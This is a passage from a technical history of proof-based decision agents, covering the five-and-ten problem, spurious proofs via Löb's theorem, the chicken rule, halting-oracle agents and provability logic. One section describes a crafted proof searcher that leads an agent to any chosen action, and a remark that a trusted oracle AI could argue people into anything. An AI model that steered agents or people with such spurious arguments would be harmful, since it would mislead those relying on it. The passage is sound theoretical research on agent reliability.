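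For an agent without a default, however, the Löbian step is less simple. *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, another forum post, argues that such an agent cannot prove "if P is provable, I will take the five", because it might first find a proof that favours the ten and stop there. To rule this out, the agent would again have to assume that its own system is consistent. The post also considers an agent that looks only for a proof of P, but that agent is hard-coded to act on one arbitrary sentence, so its behaviour is no surprise.

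The objection is a good one against agents that stop at the first ranking they find. Demski and Garrabrant's agent differs from both agents in the post because it considers nine sentences instead of one and keeps going after it finds a proof that favours the ten. It is vulnerable because it treats one bill as the default and abandons it after a single proof.

### Slepnev's proof searcher

*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which Slepnev posted as cousin_it in March 2012, describes an agent that itself has no preference for either action. A separate program gives the agent a proof, and the agent checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is the best one available, the agent takes that action. Otherwise, it decides by some other method.

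Slepnev's first attempt at writing this down failed because it required a proof to contain itself. The universe program ran the agent on a particular proof, and that proof had to include a statement about what the agent would do when given that same proof. To quote itself in full within a longer statement, the proof would have to be longer than itself. Slepnev therefore replaced the proof with a program Q() that generates it. A statement can refer to Q() by its code, which may be short even if its output is very long.

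The universe program U() does the following:

- if A(Q()) = 1, return 5
- otherwise, return 10

The agent A, when given a proof, does the following:

- if the proof is valid, and its conclusion has the form "A(Q()) = a → U() = u, and A(Q()) ≠ a → U() ≤ u", return a
- otherwise, choose in some other way

The required conclusion, that taking a yields u and doing anything else yields no more than u, is a natural way to say that a is the best action. Action 1 is the worse action here, since it yields 5 when the agent could get 10.

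Let X be the sentence "A(Q()) = 1 → U() = 5, and A(Q()) ≠ 1 → U() ≤ 5". The program Q() goes through all possible proofs, looks for a proof of X, and returns it if it finds one. X mentions Q() and Q() mentions X, which quining makes possible. The argument then has four steps:

1. Suppose X is provable. Q() goes through every proof, so it finds a proof of X and hands it to the agent.
2. The agent checks the proof, sees that it is valid and has the right form, and returns 1.
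3. U() returns 5, which makes the first half of X true. The second half is vacuously true, because the agent has returned 1.
4. PA can carry out steps 1 to 3, so it proves □X → X. By Löb's theorem it proves X.

Q() therefore finds a proof, and the agent takes action 1 and gets 5. Q() does not limit proof length, so the original theorem is enough. One reader commented that the proof system was unsound, since it seems to prove that action 2 yields at most 5, but then withdrew the comment. X contains that claim only as a conditional, and the agent makes its premise false by taking action 1.

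The argument would still work if action 1 were much worse. For any action, a designer could write the utility it really yields into X, and the corresponding Q() would lead the agent to take it. Slepnev concluded that a guarantee of valid arguments is not enough to make a "mathematical intuition module" suitable for a UDT agent, because valid arguments can make the agent choose arbitrary actions. The proof searchers in Slepnev's earlier posts were safe because of how they worked, not just because their proofs were valid.

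In the discussion, Nesov identified two features that make Q() dangerous: it rejects genuine arguments and accepts only a spurious one, and the agent acts on whatever Q() returns. Q() differs from an ordinary search, which accepts any proof, only in what Nesov called "motivated skepticism". It still finds a proof, though one might have expected such a selective search to run forever. Nesov added, with a smiley, that this was a new level of danger for an "oracle AI", a system that only answers questions, since an oracle that people take seriously "can argue you into doing anything at all".

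Q() is impractical to run because its running time grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Slepnev had first tried and failed to write a version that builds the proof directly from the steps of Löb's theorem. A reader called gRR suggested joining a proof that "if Q() returns a valid proof of X, then X", a proof that Q() does return one, and finally X itself.

Orthonormal asked whether a similar failure could happen without a malicious searcher, if the agent goes through all proofs in order of length and acts on the first one that shows some action to be best. Slepnev did not know whether someone could write a universe program in which a chosen spurious proof comes first. gRR proposed a series of such programs. Slepnev objected to one of the first because the agent might find a different proof earlier, so the code did not show that "if this sentence is provable, then it is true".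 In a later version, U() itself first looked for the spurious proof and changed its payments if it found one. gRR then realised that U() would find such a proof with any agent. Action 1 really was the best action in that universe, so the agent had not been misled. gRR also tried giving U() a stronger proof system than the agent's, and Slepnev questioned a step in that argument as well.

The argument against Q() is therefore a complete proof, but the arguments in that discussion against an impartial search that stops at its first result were less secure.

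### How the failure can happen by accident

Slepnev did think that a designer could build a bad proof searcher by accident. For example, the universe program above could have a long, complicated computation added to its second branch, just before it returns 10. The program would return the same values as before, but a genuine proof that action 2 is best would be longer, because it would have to follow the computation to its end to show that the branch yields 10. The spurious proof for action 1 would stay about the same length, because it establishes what happens when the agent takes action 1 and rules out the other branch by showing that the agent never reaches it.

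Now suppose that the designer, to save time, has the search begin with the actions that are likely to have shorter proofs. This order has nothing to do with which action is better, but it puts action 1 first. If any proof in favour of action 1 is enough to settle the choice before the search turns to action 2, the agent is very close to Q(), and Löb's theorem applies as it did with the default of ten dollars.

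In another variation, the long computation returns 0 instead of 10. Action 1 is now the better action, and the agent may well take it, but it would do so because of the same spurious proof as before, without having worked out what the other branch returns. An observer who judged the agent by its choices would see nothing wrong with it.

Demski and Garrabrant describe a similar effect in the five-and-ten problem. Their agent without a default looks for short proofs first and takes whichever bill the first proof favours. With the usual U() it takes the ten, because the genuine proof is very short. They then replace U() with a program that provably returns the same values but is harder to predict. Spurious proofs bypass the complicated part, so they do not get much longer, and the shortest proof is now a spurious one. The comments on *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* make the same point in terms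 of likelihood. In simple cases the search will probably find the right proof first, but a spurious one becomes more likely as the universe becomes more complicated, and the real universe is complicated.

Slepnev's objection to gRR applies to these agents too, because one still has to explain how PA can prove that no contrary proof comes first. The comparison of proof lengths is easier to accept.

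### Which agents are vulnerable

By the end of 2013, Fallenstein could say more generally which designs have the problem. The note from the December workshop starts with a rule that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had published earlier that year, under which an agent takes an action only if it has proved that the action achieves a certain goal. This agent and Slepnev's agent both search for proofs about the results of their own actions, but only Slepnev's needs to know what would have happened if it had acted differently.

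Spurious counterfactuals don't mislead the goal-seeking agent because, like the 2010 agent, it takes the action named in the conditional it acts on, which makes the premise true. There may be any number of vacuous theorems about the other actions, but the agent doesn't use them.

An agent that only wants a certain amount of utility, which economists call a satisficer, has the same structure. Suppose its goal is to get at least $7. It can take the five only if it proves that doing so yields at least $7. But it would then take the five and get $5, making the proved statement false, so a sound system contains no such proof. If the goal were at least $3, the agent might take either bill. Neither choice would be a mistake by its own standard, but only because that standard does not require it to compare the bills.

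A maximiser does have to compare them. As Fallenstein describes it, Slepnev's system proves one value for each action and takes the action with the highest value. It could prove that taking the five yields 5 and that taking the ten yields 1, and so take the five. The second theorem would then be vacuously true, because the agent doesn't take the ten. The 2010 agent avoids this mistake only if its comparison also includes the ten's actual value of 10.

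Realistic agents can seldom find the best possible action, let alone prove that it is the best, but the problem can arise even when an agent only looks for an improvement. Fallenstein describes such an agent, called a meliorizer, which takes a fallback action unless it can prove, within a time limit, that another action yields more. Many practical systems could reasonably work like this. If the fallback is to take the ten, the agent may prove that taking the five yields 5 and taking the ten yields 1, and so take the five. The claim about the ten is then vacuously true because the agent doesn't take it. Fallenstein notes that Slepnev's construction is easy to adapt to this case.

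| Agent | What it proves before acting | Can a spurious proof mislead it? |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-seeker | this action achieves the goal | no |
| Satisficer | this action yields at least a fixed amount | no |
| Maximiser | a value for each action, so that it can pick the highest | yes, unless the genuine values are also in the comparison |
| Meliorizer | this action yields more than the fallback | yes |

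The short agent from *Embedded Agency* is a meliorizer whose fallback is taking the ten. Improving on a known option is normally a more modest goal than maximising, but here it makes matters worse, because the agent will act on a single misleading comparison without looking for a better-supported one.

### Is the agent contrived?

In the discussion of *Decision Theory*, Ian Televan objected that the agent's code is not written to maximise anything. It returns 5 if a certain kind of proof exists, and such a proof exists, so on this view nothing has gone wrong when it returns 5. Demski agreed with the description but said that a design should be judged by whether it does well. This agent takes $5 when it could have $10, and someone who had never heard of spurious proofs might write one like it by accident. Demski added that the code came from something people had "seriously proposed at some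 point".

Televan also suggested running the reasoning for both the agent and a copy with its two outputs exchanged, and keeping only the values consistent with both. This leaves only the correct pair, 5 for taking the five and 10 for taking the ten. Demski replied that the problem also goes away if the agent ignores what it knows about its own code, but that the aim is for the agent to decide well without being given such a boundary between itself and its environment.

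*Agency and the unreliable autonomous car* (Flint, 2021) moves the problem to a more familiar setting. A self-driving car has to choose between a fast route, which would get its passenger there at 1 pm, and a slow route, which would take until 2 pm. It has an accurate map of the roads and an accurate model of its own program. It lists all nine sentences of the form "if I take the fast route I arrive at X, and if I take the slow route I arrive at Y", where X and Y are each 1, 2 or 3 pm. It shuffles the sentences and tries to prove each in turn, searching proofs of up to a million characters. When it finds a proof, it takes the route with the earlier arrival time in that sentence.

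By chance, the first sentence is "if I take the fast route I arrive at 3 pm, and if I take the slow route I arrive at 2 pm". The car reasons that if this sentence has a proof, it will find the proof and take the slow route. It will then arrive at 2 pm, and the claim about the fast route will be vacuously true. By Löb's theorem, the sentence therefore has a proof, so the car takes the slow route.

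The sentence's position in the list matters. Because it comes first, the car doesn't have to prove that it will fail to find a proof of some earlier sentence, so the objection about contrary proofs does not arise. If the shuffle had put "fast at 1 pm, slow at 3 pm" first, the same argument would have made the car take the fast route, because of an equally vacuous claim about the slow one.

One reader objected that Löb's theorem does not apply to a search limited to a million characters. Flint conceded that the bounded case was more delicate, referred to Critch's paper without having studied it closely, and estimated about an 85% chance that the whole technical argument was correct. Critch's theorem answers the general objection, but it doesn't guarantee that a million characters is long enough for it to apply.

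Other readers asked why anyone would build such a car, since a navigation program can estimate each route's time from distance and traffic and choose the quicker one. Flint agrees that logic doesn't require engineers to do anything else. But letting the car consider its own program has some use. If the program takes left turns quickly and right turns slowly, the best route has few right turns, and the car could discover this by examining its own code instead of relying on a rule that someone added by hand. It also seems very reasonable to consider each action, look for a proof of its consequences and choose the best action, and Flint found it "deeply surprising" that this procedure fails so completely.

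Another objection was that no machine can contain a perfect model of itself. Flint answered that the car needs only a model good enough to predict what its program will do, which it has, and that a more detailed model would lead it to the same mistake. A different reader thought the theorem was irrelevant and the engineers had made an ordinary programming error, writing a material conditional where they meant "if I do this, that will happen". That diagnosis seems right, but it doesn't tell the engineers which conditional to use instead.

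A reply to *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* concedes more to the critics than most. It argues that the breakdown is not inevitable, and that the problem usually can't arise until someone alters the algorithm, deliberately breaking it in a way that may be instructive. On this account, the agent will take the ten, and the problem tests how it reasons about a situation in which it takes the five, including what it was thinking when it did so.

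Televan described how a person manages this. When comparing two options, Televan imagines choosing each in turn and fails to notice that someone determined to get the most cannot choose the worse one. Noticing this would make the comparison incoherent. Demski thought many people would recognise this description, and that the task was to find a way to make a formal agent "selectively blind" that reliably gives good results.

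## 2011 to 2014: agents built so that they cannot prove what they will do

By the argument from two values that applied to the 2010 agent, PA can prove both a spurious and a genuine value for an action only if it can also prove that the agent does not take that action. A designer can therefore protect an agent from spurious proofs by making sure PA never proves which actions the agent will reject.

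In April 2011, Nesov found a simple way to keep an agent from proving what it will do. The original wording was "immediately perform any action that implies absurdity". In the usual version, an agent that proves it will not take an action takes it at once. This is called the chicken rule, or "playing chicken with the universe", after the game in which two drivers head straight for each other and the one who swerves loses. An agent with this rule would falsify any proof that it will not take some action. A sound system proves nothing false, so it contains no such proof.

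The rule requires the agent to take the five if it proves that it won't. If PA is sound, the agent never has to follow the rule. The rule works because its presence in the agent's code changes what PA can prove about the agent.

Nesov's essay *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012) compares the method to the standard proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program halts. If such a predictor existed, someone could write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and then does the opposite of what was predicted. An agent can do the same to weaker predictors if it can work out what they would predict. With the chicken rule, the predictor is the agent's own proof system.

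### An agent with an oracle

An ordinary program can't apply the rule to all proofs, because it would never finish searching them. Slepnev therefore gave the agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, from December 2011, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given program halts. The agent uses it to find out whether a proof exists, by asking about a program that searches for that proof and halts if it finds it. The agent A() then does the following:

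1. For each action a in turn, ask whether PA proves A() ≠ a. If it does, return a immediately.
2. For each action a, find a utility u such that PA proves A() = a → U() = u. If some action has no such u, give up.
3. Return the action with the highest u found in step 2.

Step 2 needs only one value per action, so a spurious value could mislead the agent if the agent found it first. Slepnev rules this out with two lemmas. He states them for Newcomb's problem, but they work the same way for the two bills.

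PA proves the genuine conditionals A() = 5 → U() = 5 and A() = 10 → U() = 10 (Lemma 1). Both follow from the code of U() alone.

Lemma 2 is that, if PA is sound, it proves no other values. Suppose it also proved A() = 10 → U() = 0. Since U() can't return both 10 and 0, PA would prove A() ≠ 10. In step 1, the agent would then return 10, unless it had already found a proof of A() ≠ 5 and returned 5. Either way, the agent would take an action that PA had proved it would not take, so PA would be unsound.

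So step 1 has no effect, step 2 finds payoffs of 5 and 10, and step 3 returns the ten. In Newcomb's problem, the agent finds payoffs of 1,000,000 and 1,000 and takes only the opaque box. The result also covers the Prisoner's Dilemma between two identical agents.

The chicken rule blocks the Löbian argument that Demski and Garrabrant's agent takes the five. That argument requires a proof in PA that if PA proves "the five yields 5 and the ten yields 0", the agent takes the five. But PA would then also prove A() ≠ 10, and an agent that checks the ten first would take the ten.

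PA also can't prove what the agent will choose from a record of its computation, as it can for an ordinary program that halts. The record includes the oracle's answers that certain proofs do not exist, and PA cannot confirm those answers. Slepnev says the oracle puts determinism "just out of the formal system's reach". The agent still has only one possible output, and a reader who trusts PA can prove what it is.

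One reader thought this was contradictory, because if a system proves both lemmas and that the agent takes only the opaque box, an agent using that system in step 1 would take both boxes. Others replied that the reader and the agent use different systems. The agent could use PA while the reader uses set theory, which is strong enough to prove that PA is sound. If the agent used set theory, the reader would need to trust an even stronger system.

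### What "optimal" means for this agent

Slepnev's 2010 agent needed a limit on proof length, and nothing in the universe program determined what that limit should be. In the comments on the January 2012 post *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, Slepnev recalls that the main reason for introducing the oracle was to remove this arbitrary limit.

The oracle agent is much less practical than its predecessor, but it gives a cleaner definition. If PA proves that some action is best, the agent takes it. "Optimal" here means optimal according to a particular formal system, in this case PA. Slepnev told one reader that the aim at this stage was to define optimisation mathematically, not yet to build a good optimiser. Another reader pointed out that a program that always returns 1 also solves Newcomb's problem, and Slepnev answered that the oracle agent works for many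 different universe programs.

The definition applies only if every action has a provable value. A reader suggested treating an action with no provable value as worth 0. Slepnev agreed that the agent could run this way but didn't want to call it optimal. Such cases often come from games between players with different payoffs, and he had no good solution for those games.

Under this rule, PA does not prove A() ≠ a for any action a, so adding the assumption A() = a to PA never produces a contradiction. Each action therefore has its own consistent theory of what follows from it, even though the agent takes only one action. One commenter thought this might solve a long-standing problem about counterfactuals, but soon became less enthusiastic. One could get the same theories by replacing every occurrence of the agent in the universe with an equivalent program that PA cannot analyse. But this requires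 finding every occurrence, and anyone who could do that would already have solved the problem.

### The order of the checks

Slepnev first wrote that a spurious proof would make the proof system *inconsistent*, but readers persuaded him to change this to *unsound*. The correction matters because the rule can be violated in two ways, which have different consequences. Suppose the agent has two actions and checks a before b in step 1.

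- If PA proves A() ≠ a, the agent returns a. PA can verify that this proof exists and can read the code of A(), so it also proves A() = a. PA is then inconsistent.
- If PA proves A() ≠ b, the agent returns b unless PA also proves A() ≠ a. PA can repeat the previous argument, so it knows that it would prove A() ≠ a only if it were inconsistent. It therefore proves "if PA is consistent, then A() = b". Together with A() ≠ b, this gives a proof in PA that PA is inconsistent. That is false if PA is consistent, but it isn't a contradiction.

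So with two actions, the argument needs only that PA does not prove its own inconsistency, which is a weaker assumption than soundness. Equivalently, PA must remain consistent when "PA is consistent" is added as an axiom. *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents*, a post from February 2012, uses this weaker assumption in written-out proofs about a two-action agent that is a formula of arithmetic instead of a program with an oracle. The post originally described part of the construction as computable, but this claim was withdrawn after a reader's questions.

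In March 2013, a LessWrong contributor found a case in which the order of the checks affects the result. The contributor had assumed, as seems natural, that the order would have no effect because the agent never acts on the checks. The argument uses a model of PA, meaning a structure in which all of PA's axioms hold. Because PA can't prove its own consistency, it has models in which "PA is inconsistent" is true. In such a model, every sentence counts as provable, so the agent takes whichever action it checks first. This isn't what happens among the actual natural numbers, but everything PA proves must also hold in this model.

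Now let two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma. Their code is the same except that one, call it D-first, checks betrayal first, and the other, C-first, checks cooperation first. A player who betrays a cooperator gets 5, the betrayed player gets 0, and betrayal always pays more than 0. In the odd model, D-first betrays and gets 5, while C-first cooperates and gets 0. This limits what PA can prove:

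1. The only value PA could prove for cooperation by C-first is 0. Betrayal is worth more than that, so C-first never cooperates.
2. The only value PA could prove for betrayal by D-first is 5. If PA did prove it, D-first would betray and, since PA is sound, would actually get 5.
3. D-first can get 5 only if C-first cooperates, which line 1 rules out.
4. PA therefore proves no value for betrayal by D-first, and D-first gives up in step 2.

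Either agent would cooperate with an exact copy of itself. The same limit applies in any universe, because PA can prove at most one value for the action an agent checks first, namely the value U() returns in such a model. Having the agent go through all theorems and react to the first one of the form A() ≠ a doesn't remove the difficulty, since two agents might go through the theorems in different orders.

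The example shows how little the agents can differ, but it doesn't refute *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, because Slepnev had claimed success in the Prisoner's Dilemma only for identical agents. He answered that if the other player is a copy with an innocent-looking change, it is unclear whether an agent should cooperate without being able to prove that the copy will too. He thought that UDT was essentially a theory for a single player looking for exact counterparts of itself, and that games between different agents probably needed a new idea.

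### Doing without the oracle

In 2012 several people looked for computable versions. *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT* addressed a problem in step 3, where the oracle agent compares utilities. No procedure can decide in general whether two real numbers are equal, even with a halting oracle. The post therefore has the agent spend a fixed time searching for proofs of lower bounds, of the form A() = a → U() ≥ u, where u is a fraction. The agent then takes the action with the highest u.

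This agent needs neither an oracle nor the chicken rule. Like the 2010 agent, it is safe because it makes the premise of the conditional it acts on true. Its drawback is that it needs a time limit again. A reader suggested stopping when the agent had upper *and* lower bounds that separated the actions. The author answered that in Newcomb's problem the agent might quickly prove that it won't take only the opaque box, deduce that taking only that box yields exactly 0, and take both boxes. An agent with the chicken rule would have no such proof to start from.

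Dropping the time limit by using a more powerful oracle doesn't work either. A commenter on the 2013 problem proposed an agent that considers *all* provable lower bounds and returns the action with the highest one, or an error if there is no highest. Suppose PA proves that the agent returns an error. Then every claim about what happens if it takes some action has a premise that PA can disprove, so PA proves arbitrarily high bounds. There is then no highest bound, and the agent returns an error. By Löb's theorem, PA does prove that the agent returns an error, so the agent returns one.

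Nesov's computable version keeps the chicken rule but applies it only for a limited time, which Nesov calls a "finite diagonal step". This works because an agent only has to avoid predicting its choice until it makes the choice. Suppose there is a genuine proof of each action's value, and the longest has length L. An agent that searches proofs in order of length will have all the genuine values once it has covered length L. Any spurious proof it finds before then is also no longer than L, and joining it to the genuine proof for the same action gives a proof, at most a few steps longer than 2L, that the agent does not take that action. So if the agent first checks all proofs up to a little over 2L and contradicts any that predict its choice, a sound system can't contain a spurious proof short enough to mislead it.

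The designer has to know L in advance. One reader noticed that the length of the check is part of the agent's code, so lengthening the check might lengthen proofs about the agent and raise L again. This doesn't happen in Newcomb's problem, because the genuine proofs don't mention the code of A(). Nesov accepted that it could happen in other problems, and that the method would then need an upper bound on L that still holds for the longer check.

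Slepnev's *A model of UDT without proof limits*, also from 2012, lets the agent find the length for itself:

1. Search for proofs of the form A() = a → U() = u until there is at least one for each action.
2. Let L be the length of the longest proof found. Search all proofs shorter than 10^L for one of A() ≠ a, and return a if there is one.
3. Otherwise, return the action with the highest u from step 1.

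With the two bills, suppose the agent finds a spurious proof in step 1 that the ten yields 0. A proof has to state what it proves, so L is probably larger than the length of the code of U(). For a universe this simple, proofs shorter than 10^L will include the genuine proof that the ten yields 10. Together, the spurious and genuine proofs give a short proof of A() ≠ 10, which makes the agent take the ten in step 2. PA would then have proved a falsehood, so the agent can't have found the spurious proof.

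Readers asked whether it would be enough to check proofs up to length L + 1 instead of 10^L. Slepnev thought that L + 1 should work in practice, but that 10^L made it easier to prove things about the agent. Nesov gave a better reason for using 10^L. If one proof about an action is only ten characters shorter than a competing one, that is hardly a reason to believe the shorter proof. With 10^L, the check in step 2 ensures that any competing proof is enormously longer.

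The agent can fail in a universe where the spurious proof is exponentially shorter than the genuine one. Slepnev expected that someone could construct such a universe but had not found one. Replacing U() with another program that returns the same value might also break the proof that the agent chooses well. Slepnev was content with this, because two programs that return the same value need not pose the same decision problem.

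### The first value an agent looks for

None of this shows that an agent needs the chicken rule. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen, 2014) examines what proof-searching agents do without it. The agent has an oracle and a list of possible utilities for each action. For each action, it goes down the list, asking the oracle whether PA proves that the action yields that utility, and records the first utility for which the answer is yes. It then takes the action with the highest recorded utility, breaking ties by a fixed rule.

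The genuine utility of action a is u(a), and the agent's first guess, the utility at the top of its list for a, is f(a). Only these two numbers can end up in the record, whatever the order of the rest of the list. PA proves the genuine value u(a), so if it also proves some other value, it proves that the agent does not take a. It then proves every value for a, including f(a), which the agent has already asked about and accepted.

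To state the theorem, let x ≻ y mean that x is larger than y, or that the two are equal and the tie rule favours x's action.

- Action b is *above* action a if u(b) ≻ u(a), so that b is genuinely better or wins the tie.
- Action b *dominates* action a if u(b) ≻ f(a) and f(b) ≻ f(a), so that both b's genuine value and its first guess beat a's first guess.
- An action is *safe* if it dominates every action above it and no action below it dominates it.

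Benson-Tilsen's theorem is that there is always exactly one safe action, and the agent takes it.

The proof uses Löb's theorem to rule out the other actions. Suppose action a is below b but dominates it. Within PA, assume that PA proves the agent does not take b. Then the agent records f(b) for b and either f(a) or u(a) for a. Both f(a) and u(a) beat f(b), so the agent does not take b. PA therefore proves that if "the agent does not take b" is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that the agent does not take b, and the agent rejects b. A similar argument rules out any action that fails to dominate one above it.

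In the five-and-ten problem the genuine values are 5 and 10, so the ten is above the five. The agent takes the five if the five dominates the ten, and otherwise it takes the ten. Working through the definitions for several first guesses gives these results:

| First guess for the five | First guess for the ten | Ties go to | Recorded for the five | Recorded for the ten | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
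| 5 | 0 | the ten | 5 | 0 | the five |
| 0 | 0 | the ten | 0 | 10 | the ten |
| 0 | 0 | the five | 5 | 0 | the five |
| 10 | 10 | the ten | 10 | 10 | the ten |
| 10 | 10 | the five | 5 | 10 | the ten |

If the first guesses are 5 for the five and 0 for the ten, the five's first guess and its genuine value of 5 both beat the ten's first guess. The five therefore dominates the ten, and the agent takes $5. This is the usual failure, in which the agent records a spurious value of 0 for the ten.

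When both first guesses are 0, the agent's choice between $5 and $10 depends on the rule for breaking ties, which a designer would probably not expect to matter. If ties go to the ten, the five's first guess does not beat the ten's, so the five does not dominate and the agent takes the ten. It does so for a bad reason, because it has recorded a spurious 0 for the five. If ties go to the five, the same reasoning applies with the two reversed, and the agent takes $5.

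With first guesses of 10 and 10, the agent takes the ten whichever way ties go, because the five's genuine value is less than the ten's first guess. But when ties go to the ten, PA can prove this choice in advance, since the agent records 10 for the ten and can't record more for the five. The agent then records 10 for the five as well. It still makes the right choice, even though it knows what it will do and has a false value for the five.

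### Why the highest guess is the safe one

A designer who knows only which actions and utilities are possible needs first guesses that work whatever the genuine values are. Benson-Tilsen has the agent start with the highest possible utility for every action or, if there is no highest, with a symbol, ∞, that ranks above every number. No genuine value exceeds these guesses, so no action dominates a better one.

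In the version with ∞, the first item on the list of utilities is in effect the chicken rule. No action yields ∞, so PA can prove that an action yields it only by proving that the agent does not take that action. The agent would then record ∞ for the action and have to take either that action or another with the same record. Either way, it would take an action that PA had proved it would not take, which is impossible if PA is sound.

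A corollary is that this is the *only* choice of first guesses that guarantees the best available action. Suppose the lowest first guess, for some action a, is less than some possible utility y. If another action b really yields y, then b dominates a, because b's first guess is at least as high as a's. The agent then never takes a, although a might really yield more than y.

The last step requires a possible utility above y. If there are only finitely many utilities, y may be the highest, and the corollary then has small exceptions. For example, suppose the only possible utilities are 0 and 10, and ties go to the second of two actions. Then first guesses of 10 for action 1 and 0 for action 2 also never fail, because action 1 can dominate action 2 only if it really yields 10, the highest possible utility. When the utilities have no upper limit, the corollary holds as stated.

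The result is about a fairly narrow class of agents. The agent has finitely many actions and reasons only by proof, using an oracle for what PA can prove. Its utility depends only on which action it takes. PA is sound and can prove the actual result of each action. The agent knows its search order, and with the oracle, a proof exists exactly when the agent will find it. That equivalence can't always be assumed in PA for an ordinary program.

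Under these assumptions, the agent could also use the outside reader's method and replace itself with a program that always takes the same bill. This shortcut doesn't require the agent to recognise other copies of itself. Benson-Tilsen wants to understand agents that can use logic to do so, and therefore considers only proofs about the agent itself.

### Objections to deliberate self-ignorance

Benson-Tilsen showed how hard the chicken rule is to replace but was still dissatisfied with it, objecting that the agent seems to sabotage its own self-knowledge on purpose. Knowing what one will do is useful for making plans, but the agent prevents itself from knowing because its method of comparing actions can't handle that knowledge. The row of the table with two guesses of 10 and ties going to the ten suggests that self-knowledge isn't always harmful, but it does no harm there only because the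 false value the agent records for the five is no higher than the ten's.

It is also unclear whether an agent that could edit its own code would keep the rule. Anyone who trusts PA would expect the rule never to run, and programmers usually delete code that never runs. Without the rule, the agent might again act on spurious proofs.

An agent that conditions on its own actions has trouble with any action of probability 0. The obvious counterpart of the chicken rule is to take such an action immediately. Benson-Tilsen warned that in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this rule might only raise the action's probability from 0 to an infinitesimal, a quantity smaller than every positive real number. Later work on Troll Bridge covers the chicken rule for agents that use probabilities.

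A more recent post, *Two Issues with Playing Chicken with the Universe*, argues that the rule can miss spurious proofs. Its example is an agent that always pictures a number just before choosing it. From scans of its brain, the agent might prove that it will picture a 5 without first proving that it will choose the five. Choosing the ten would mean picturing a 10, which contradicts the scans, so anything follows from supposing that it takes the ten. The post says that the rule doesn't help because the agent has proved only what it will picture, not what it will choose.

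This argument fails against Slepnev's oracle agent. If choosing the ten contradicts something PA has proved, then PA also proves that the agent does not choose the ten, and step 1 covers every sentence PA can prove. The example could be a problem for an agent that checks only some proofs if it finds the spurious value before the proof that would trigger the rule. The post's broader objection is that the rule is a "hack" that avoids one kind of contradiction without explaining how to construct counterfactuals. This objection is harder to answer, because the lemmas show that the agent compares the right values only in problems where PA can already prove them.

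Benson-Tilsen took the theorem as slight evidence that agents that know every logical consequence of their beliefs may have to limit their self-knowledge in this way. The paper suggests studying agents that lack this knowledge and are uncertain about mathematical facts they have not yet worked out. Slepnev and Fallenstein meanwhile kept working with proofs, but moved from oracles to provability logic. *From halting oracles to modal logic*, from February 2015, takes an agent that looks for the best outcome it can prove and has no separate chicken step, and translates it into that logic.

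## 2012 to 2015: proof-based agents in provability logic

Working out what a proof-searching agent does usually takes a separate argument for each agent and universe, and several of the arguments from 2012 contained mistakes. Provability logic turns much of this work into calculation. It has the usual "and", "or", "not" and "if … then", letters that stand for statements, ⊤ for a truth, ⊥ for a contradiction, and □, which here means "PA proves". Logicians call this logic GL, after Gödel and Löb. Its characteristic axiom is the formalized version of Löb's theorem, □(□P → P) → □P. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, this formula first appeared in a 1963 paper on the logical basis of ethics.

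GL can express only a small part of arithmetic, but it proves everything in that part that PA can prove. As *A primer on provability logic* explains, GL proves a formula exactly when PA proves every statement made by replacing the formula's letters with sentences of arithmetic. A program can also decide whether GL proves any given formula, which no program can do for PA.

The definition of an agent that reasons about itself refers to itself, as Gödel's sentence does. In GL, Gödel's sentence is a letter p defined by p ↔ ¬□p, meaning that p is true exactly when PA does not prove it. In 1975, de Jongh and Sambin independently proved that a definition of this kind has a solution, called a fixed point, as long as the letter occurs only inside □. The fixed point is a formula without that letter, an algorithm can compute it, and any two fixed points of the same definition are provably equivalent.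 The condition about □ excludes definitions such as p ↔ ¬p, which has no solution, and p ↔ p, which every statement satisfies.

### Evaluating a formula one world at a time

Arbital's *Fixed point theorem of provability logic* shows how to compute fixed points with a table. The rows are "worlds", numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. Within a world, "and", "or", "not" and "if … then" work as usual. □P is true at a world if P is true at every earlier world. World 0 has no earlier worlds, so every □P is true there, including □⊥, the statement that PA proves a contradiction.

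Here is the calculation for Gödel's sentence and for Henkin's.

| World | □p | Gödel's sentence, p ↔ ¬□p | □q | Henkin's sentence, q ↔ □q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | false | true | true |
| 1 | false | true | true | true |
| 2 | false | true | true | true |

At each world, we compute the boxed formula from the rows above, then the sentence itself. Gödel's sentence is false at world 0 and true at every later world. ¬□⊥, "PA is consistent", has the same values, so the two are equivalent. Henkin's sentence is true at every world, so it is equivalent to ⊤, which agrees with Löb's answer to Henkin's question.

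The values always settle. Once P is false at some world, □P is false at every later world, so □P can change only once, from true to false. If none of the boxed parts of a formula changes from one world to the next, none of them will change later. A formula with n boxes therefore settles by world n.

The value a formula settles on is its true value. □⊥ is true only at world 0, □□⊥ only at worlds 0 and 1, and so on. By the normal form theorem (Boolos, *On GL*), every formula without letters is equivalent to a combination of these statements. If PA is sound, the statements are all false. At a late enough world, all the ones in a given formula's combination are false too, so the formula has its true value there. PA *proves* the formula only if it is true at every world, including the early ones. At world 0 every sentence counts as provable, as in the odd model of PA from the 2013 example of D-first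 and C-first.

The cautious agent from *Embedded Agency* is a quick example of this. In effect, it takes the five if PA proves that it takes the five. That is the definition of Henkin's sentence, so the agent takes the five at every world.

### Agents that predict each other

The first large use of GL for agents was in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied "modal agents", whose choices depend only on what PA and similar systems can prove about the opponent's behaviour. One of these is FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Unlike Critch's version, this FairBot has no limit on proof length. Against a program that always defects, it cooperates exactly when □⊥ is true, so it cooperates at world 0 and defects from world 1 on, which means that it defects in reality.

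FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it could safely defect. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this waste. PrudentBot cooperates if two conditions hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against the program that always defects.

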